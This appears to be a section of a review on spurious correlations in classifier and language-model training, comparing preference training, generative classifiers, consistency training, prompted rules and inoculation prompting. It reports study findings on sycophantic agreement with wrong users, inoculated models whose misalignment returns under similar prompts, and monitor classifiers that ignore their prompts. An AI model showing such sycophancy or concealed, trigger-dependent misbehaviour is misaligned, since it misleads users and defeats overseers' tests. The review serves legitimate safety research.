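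### Supervised and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Preference methods also use bad ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained three Llama models with each method on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had an artifact. These are average accuracies at 10% and then at 90%:

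| Task and artifact | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain certain words | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| Questions about a document: the answer is never near the start | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Questions about a document: the correct response is "no answer" | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |

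The artifact's effect is the change from 10% to 90%. The artifact in the first two rows had almost no effect on any method, and where the artifact did harm, supervised training lost the most. The researchers conclude that preference methods can be more robust in mathematics and that supervised training is more robust on questions about documents, but this mostly describes which method was more accurate to begin with.

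Even that comparison doesn't show that preference training resists artifacts. The supervised runs used a learning rate four to seven times higher and made three passes through the data, while the preference runs made one. The supervised models therefore had more opportunity to learn everything in the data, including the artifact.

### Generative classifiers

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text *x* given each label *y*, then picks the label with the highest *p*(*x*|*y*)*p*(*y*). Li and colleagues built one for text by putting a label token at the start of each passage and training a language model to predict the rest. To classify a new passage, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the passage most probable.

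They argue that this prevents gradient starvation, because a generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the text after the artifact has revealed the label. Their generative classifiers had the best accuracy under changed conditions on all five benchmarks, but only one, CivilComments, used text. On it, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

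Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, got the opposite result on the same benchmark. Their generative version of GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size they tried (32.8% against 44.8% for the pretrained models). They also rewrote film reviews, putting most positive ones in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in mock Shakespearean English. When the style matched the sentiment in 90% of the training data, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for the generative classifier and about 27% for BERT.

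Part of the disagreement probably comes from how readily each classifier calls a comment toxic. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model scored 0% in its worst group, which they treat as complete failure on that group. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F-score was 0.833, exactly what a classifier would score by calling every comment harmless if 88.6% of them were. The model had probably learned very little, and no shortcut. Li and colleagues chose their models by an accuracy measure that weights both labels equally, which favors flagging more comments, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F-score, which favors getting the common label right.

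This can't explain the results on rewritten reviews, where the two labels matter equally and the groups differ in style. The reason may be that a generative classifier adds up evidence from every word. Shakespearean style changes the probability of nearly all the words in a review, and a model that doesn't fully take the earlier words into account will count the same clue many times. Kasa and colleagues also compared small networks of almost equal size on synthetic data. The generative network's accuracy fell to nearly random as they added irrelevant inputs, which it also had to model.

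Kasa and colleagues tested a compromise that did better in some cases. They trained GPT-2 to predict the whole text with the label at the end, then used it to predict only the label. The largest model they trained from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 54.0% on CivilComments, compared with 42.2% for BERT. With pretrained models the advantage disappeared (40.6% against 44.8%), so developers don't yet have a reason to replace an ordinary pretrained classifier with this method.

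### Consistency training

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar outputs when the prompt, the answer format or the sampling method changes. It needs few human labels, because the model's own outputs provide the target. But a model that relies on a shortcut can still be perfectly consistent. For example, a classifier that sorts by language will give Spanish prose the same wrong label however someone rephrases it in Spanish.

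Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. One group of models had learned artifacts in restaurant reviews, such as a link between mentions of "ambiance" and middling ratings. The researchers reversed these links at test time. With methods that train on the model's own answers, reliance on the artifacts fell in about half of the 173 runs, which is what would be expected by chance.

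Two other methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Training the model to give the same answer to both lowered the error by an average of 13.2 points, while training it to have the same internal activations raised it by 9.5 points. Neither method's effect was consistent enough across its 20 runs to rule out chance.

The evidence of entrenchment comes from sycophancy, which was also a learned shortcut in this study. The models had trained on conversations in which a user proposed an answer to a math problem and the assistant confirmed it. The user was always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit the data equally well. At test time, the user was wrong, and consistency training reduced false confirmations in only 25% of 174 runs. False confirmations rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models, but the increase was close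 to zero in models that had already been instruction-tuned.

Training the models on their own answers, without selecting or refining them for consistency, left sycophancy almost unchanged, so the researchers blame the selection step. Agreeing with the user was the model's most stable behaviour, and selecting stable answers therefore favoured this shortcut. Consistency training can work against an artifact only if the paired prompts differ in that artifact and the model answers correctly when the artifact is absent, so this method also requires a developer who knows what the artifact is.

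## Does telling the model the rule help?

Most of the methods so far try to convey the rule through examples and labels. A language model can also follow written instructions, so a developer can put the rule in the prompt. This is most useful under perfect confounding. By Bayes' theorem, an ideal learner comparing two candidate rules would compute

odds of intended rule over artifact = prior odds × P(labels | intended rule) / P(labels | artifact)

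When the rule and a surface artifact both fit every label, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many examples there are, so the prior odds determine which one the model learns. An instruction can change those odds without any new data.

### Early tests with GPT-3

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested whether telling GPT-3 the rule helps. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. In one case, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so sentiment and topic predicted the label equally well. When the two disagreed, GPT-3's answers matched sentiment 92.4% of the time. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" cut that to 1.1%. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with "movie" and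 "food" had nearly the same effect.

The researchers then compared several such changes on four kinds of task, using the original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They measured how often each model followed the intended feature on conflicting examples. The intended feature was sometimes the dataset's usual rule, such as entailment, and sometimes another feature, such as length. Changes in this rate are given in percentage points.

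| Change to the prompt | Usual rule: original GPT-3 | Usual rule: instruction-tuned | Other feature: original GPT-3 | Other feature: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction that names the feature | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
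| Conflicting examples in place of half the originals | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

An instruction had almost no effect on the original GPT-3. It helped the instruction-tuned version slightly more than replacing half the examples with conflicting ones did, but that version still broke the usual rule on almost three in ten conflicting examples.

Instructions worked much better for some features than for others. On sentence pairs, they raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 70.7%, but its use of word overlap fell from 39.2% to 35.4%. The model was probably able to use word overlap, since the original GPT-3 followed it on 69.5% of these examples without any instruction. Si and colleagues conclude that instructions have limited effect when a model already has a strong preference, and that models are especially hard to steer toward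 features unrelated to meaning.

### Naming the feature during training

In the feature-strength study, the researchers tested instructions on classifiers they trained. They described one of the two confounded features in the prompt instead of leaving the labels X and Y unexplained. For numerical density, they asked the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained, "ignoring every other property of the text". The answer was X for a text full of exact numbers, dates or statistics, and Y for a text with essentially none. They tried naming each feature in every pair.

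Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier toward it in the large majority of cases, compared with a neutral prompt of the same form. It usually helped when the named feature was the weaker one, which is when a developer needs the help. The classifier moved away from some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, probably because they had so little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked quite well for all the safety-related features, even lying. However, these results measure only how far the classifiers moved, so they don't show how often the named feature decided the label.

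The instruction may work by changing where training starts. If it raises the correct label's probability from about 0.5 to 0.95 before training, the first corrections are ten times weaker and have less chance to teach the artifact. This would be gradient starvation in the developer's favour, because the rule would leave little gradient for learning the artifact. It would also explain why lying seems to have needed the larger model, since an instruction can't raise the correct label's probability if the model can't apply the rule.

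The instruction barely changed the linear probes' results, even though the researchers placed it before the passage, where it could affect how the model processed the text. As the earlier derivation showed, a probe follows the feature with the larger activation difference. An instruction that shifts all passages' activations by the same amount changes the baseline *c* but neither difference. To help, it would have to enlarge the named feature's difference, and the researchers found that the passage activations hardly changed. The instruction affected the model's answer, which a probe on the passage doesn't use. A developer whose data has a known confound therefore has a reason to prefer fine-tuning, with the rule in the prompt.

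### Asking for the artifact instead

Inoculation prompting does the reverse. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes the artifact, and the developer removes that text before using the model. Two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method in October 2025 (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues).

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that sentence was removed, but still often used capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish after its removal and almost never used capitals.

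Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a classifier by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

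One of their six inoculation prompts was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They trained each version of the model at least ten times and tested it without the prompt. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the correlated data. Adding a caution at test time after ordinary training made only a small difference, and even the worst of the six prompts did substantially better.

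As a control, the researchers replaced "ambiance" with "food" or "shoe size". These versions performed much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from an extra sentence in training. The method also beat the alternatives in a second experiment, where food was the artifact and the prompts had no topic lists. On data without the correlation, adding an inoculation prompt did no significant harm, so a developer who only suspects an artifact risks little by trying it.

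### Why would this work?

Both papers suggest that the prompt removes the need for training to teach the artifact. If the model already relies on ambiance because the prompt describes the pattern, the labels are less surprising and produce weaker corrections. Wichers and colleagues express this with an approximate equation, which applies to the artifact as follows:

change in reliance without the prompt = *k* × (*R** − *R*ₚ)

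Here *R** is the level of reliance on the artifact that best fits the training data, *R*ₚ is the level the prompt produces before training, and *k* is the share of the learned change that remains when the prompt is removed. For example, suppose the untrained model's reliance is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, *R** is 0.9, and *k* is 1.

| Training prompt | Reliance before training, with the prompt | Change from training | Reliance after training, without the prompt |
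|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mentions shoe size | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mentions ambiance | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The equation predicts that the prompts that produce the most reliance before training will protect best. On the restaurant reviews, reliance and protection had a correlation of 0.90. A developer could therefore screen candidate prompts without training a model for each. But this screening requires conflicting examples, because Wichers and colleagues measured reliance by comparing accuracy on reviews that followed the spurious correlation with accuracy on reviews that reversed it.

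An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea that a prompt's effect depends on what it means to the model. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when its prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

The same equation applies to anything the prompt brings out, including the behaviour the developer wants. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy without playfulness, the inoculation blocked both, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. An artifact that overlaps with the rule could cause the same problem in a classifier. In TruthfulQA, for example, denials are a misleading cue but also partly legitimate evidence.

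A more basic obstacle is perfect confounding, where the artifact determines every label. The inoculation prompt acts like the biased model in product of experts, supplying what the artifact can predict so that training has to learn the rest. With perfect confounding, there would be nothing left to learn. In the restaurant reviews, a mention of ambiance showed only that the score was 3 or 4, so the model still had to learn to tell the two apart. The Spanish answers avoid the problem because language and capitalization are separate parts of an answer, whereas a classifier outputs only a label.

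Experiments on sycophancy fit this argument, because they suggest that weakening a shortcut doesn't teach a model what to do instead. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, like those in Africa and Mani's study. Most inoculation prompts that asserted the user was right made the model agree less with wrong solutions later. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper that rebuilt this test to rule out shortcuts, found that the method rarely led models to reject the false claim and give the right answer.

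The method is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in the original sycophancy experiment, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

### When the shortcut comes back

Some of the apparent benefit may come from tying the behaviour to the training prompt. A model that has only seen a behaviour alongside a particular sentence may learn to produce it mainly when that sentence is present, so removing the sentence hides the behaviour, whatever the sentence meant. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, using seven settings based on the two original papers. In several settings, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus or bismuth, also suppressed some of what the model had learned.

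Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour too. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt helped restore that behaviour, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. The effects varied a lot between settings. The experiments used one training run per condition and didn't include the restaurant reviews. The shoe-size and food prompts failed on those reviews, which is evidence that a fixed sentence alone wasn't enough there.

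If the behaviour is tied to a prompt, similar prompts may bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models fine-tuned on insecure code, obvious lies or answers in the persona of Hitler. Inoculated models passed the standard tests for misaligned behaviour, but they misbehaved again under the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

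*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. This may partly explain why an instruction opposite to the inoculation prompt can also bring the behaviour back, since an instruction and its negation share most of their words.

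These studies concern models that write answers, but the restaurant classifier had at least a mild form of the problem. When Wichers and colleagues put a sentence about ambiance back into the test prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than an ordinarily trained model did. Mentioning categories did not by itself bring the shortcut back, since a different test prompt, which stated that scores ran from 0 to 4 "regardless of category", slightly improved accuracy with most training prompts. A developer can usually keep such wording out of a classifier's prompt but has less control over the texts to be classified, and someone who knew the inoculation prompt could try inserting similar sentences there.

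Several groups have proposed repairs. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues link both the triggers and the loss of wanted behaviour to using the same prompt on every training example (*Don't Inoculate Everything*). Gautam and Shah (2026) report that a form of consistency training reduces the triggered misbehaviour (*Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*).

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small set of additional weights. They train these weights on the unwanted behaviour alone, hold them fixed while a second set learns the task, and then discard them. In their tests, the basic version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but on average it also kept less of the wanted behaviour. It worked for behaviours that no prompt could produce in the original model, so it could help with artifacts that are hard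 to describe, such as a publisher's house style. The researchers didn't test it on classifiers.

### A classifier that stops following its prompt

Even when the rule is in the prompt throughout training, the model may learn to ignore it. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a written classification question with a single token. The training often carried over to new questions. A model trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks also got better at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, improving 75% as much as a model trained directly on that task. Rewording the question or changing the answers from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no" made no difference.

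They also found two failures. In what they call sticking, the model kept applying its training rule under a new prompt. After training the model on harmful requests, the researchers showed it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. It answered "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. In the other failure, overflowing, the model applied a broader rule than the prompt specified. After training with a question about cyberattacks, it also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when asked the same question.

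Perfect confounding can explain why a classifier ignores its prompt and why it learns a narrower rule than intended. If every training conversation comes with the same question, "answer the question in the prompt" and "flag harmful requests" fit the labels equally well, so training doesn't reward the model for using the prompt. If the only harmful conversations involve cyberattacks, "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" also fit equally well. Stating the rule in the prompt can influence what a classifier learns, but the trained classifier may still ignore the prompt. A developer can quickly test for this by asking an unrelated question about the same kind of text and seeing whether the classifier still answers the original one.

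Further training on ordinary instructions mostly fixed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order of training matters because a classification example adds only one token to the loss. In a separate experiment, Martin and Roger combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 instruction examples averaging about 4,000 tokens each, so fewer than one token in 250,000 was a label. Shuffling the two sets reduced the benefit of the classification training. Training on classification first preserved it, and giving the labels more weight also helped. Most of these experiments used a single family of models, so other families may need a different balance.

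### When the model has its own definition

The effect of a written rule also depends on how the model interprets its words. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, prompted nine models to identify toxic comments in five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity or a related category. The models averaged 80.3% accuracy when given only the category's name and 82.0% when also given the dataset's definition.

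The definition changed 11.3% of the answers, although the net gain was only 1.7 points. Since there were only two possible answers, each change either corrected an error or created one, so about 6.5% of answers became right and 4.8% became wrong. The definition corrected about a third of the original errors, close to the 34.8% that the researchers report across all their prompts. When a model was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer, prompting corrected it only 20.8% of the time.

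To see whether the models' own concepts were responsible, the researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. After they controlled for differences between datasets, models whose explanations were closer to the definition were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no such relationship. When the prompt included the definition, the correlation between similarity and accuracy fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a written definition partly makes up for a mismatch between the model's concept and the dataset's, although the evidence is correlational.

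The definition in the prompt affected how many comments the models flagged. When the researchers supplied a narrower definition from another dataset, the share of comments the models flagged was up to 12 percentage points lower than the share flagged in the labels. With the broadest definition, it was 13 points higher. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% in every case, so it was no help in detecting a wrong definition.

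One borrowed definition scored slightly higher than the correct ones, at 82.6%. The people who labelled the comments may not have followed the stated definitions closely, so some of the errors that prompting failed to correct may have been errors in the labels. These models were only prompted, and fine-tuning might change their concepts further. For a category as contested as lying, a developer should still spell out borderline cases, such as role-play and honest mistakes, in the prompt and check the answers on them separately.
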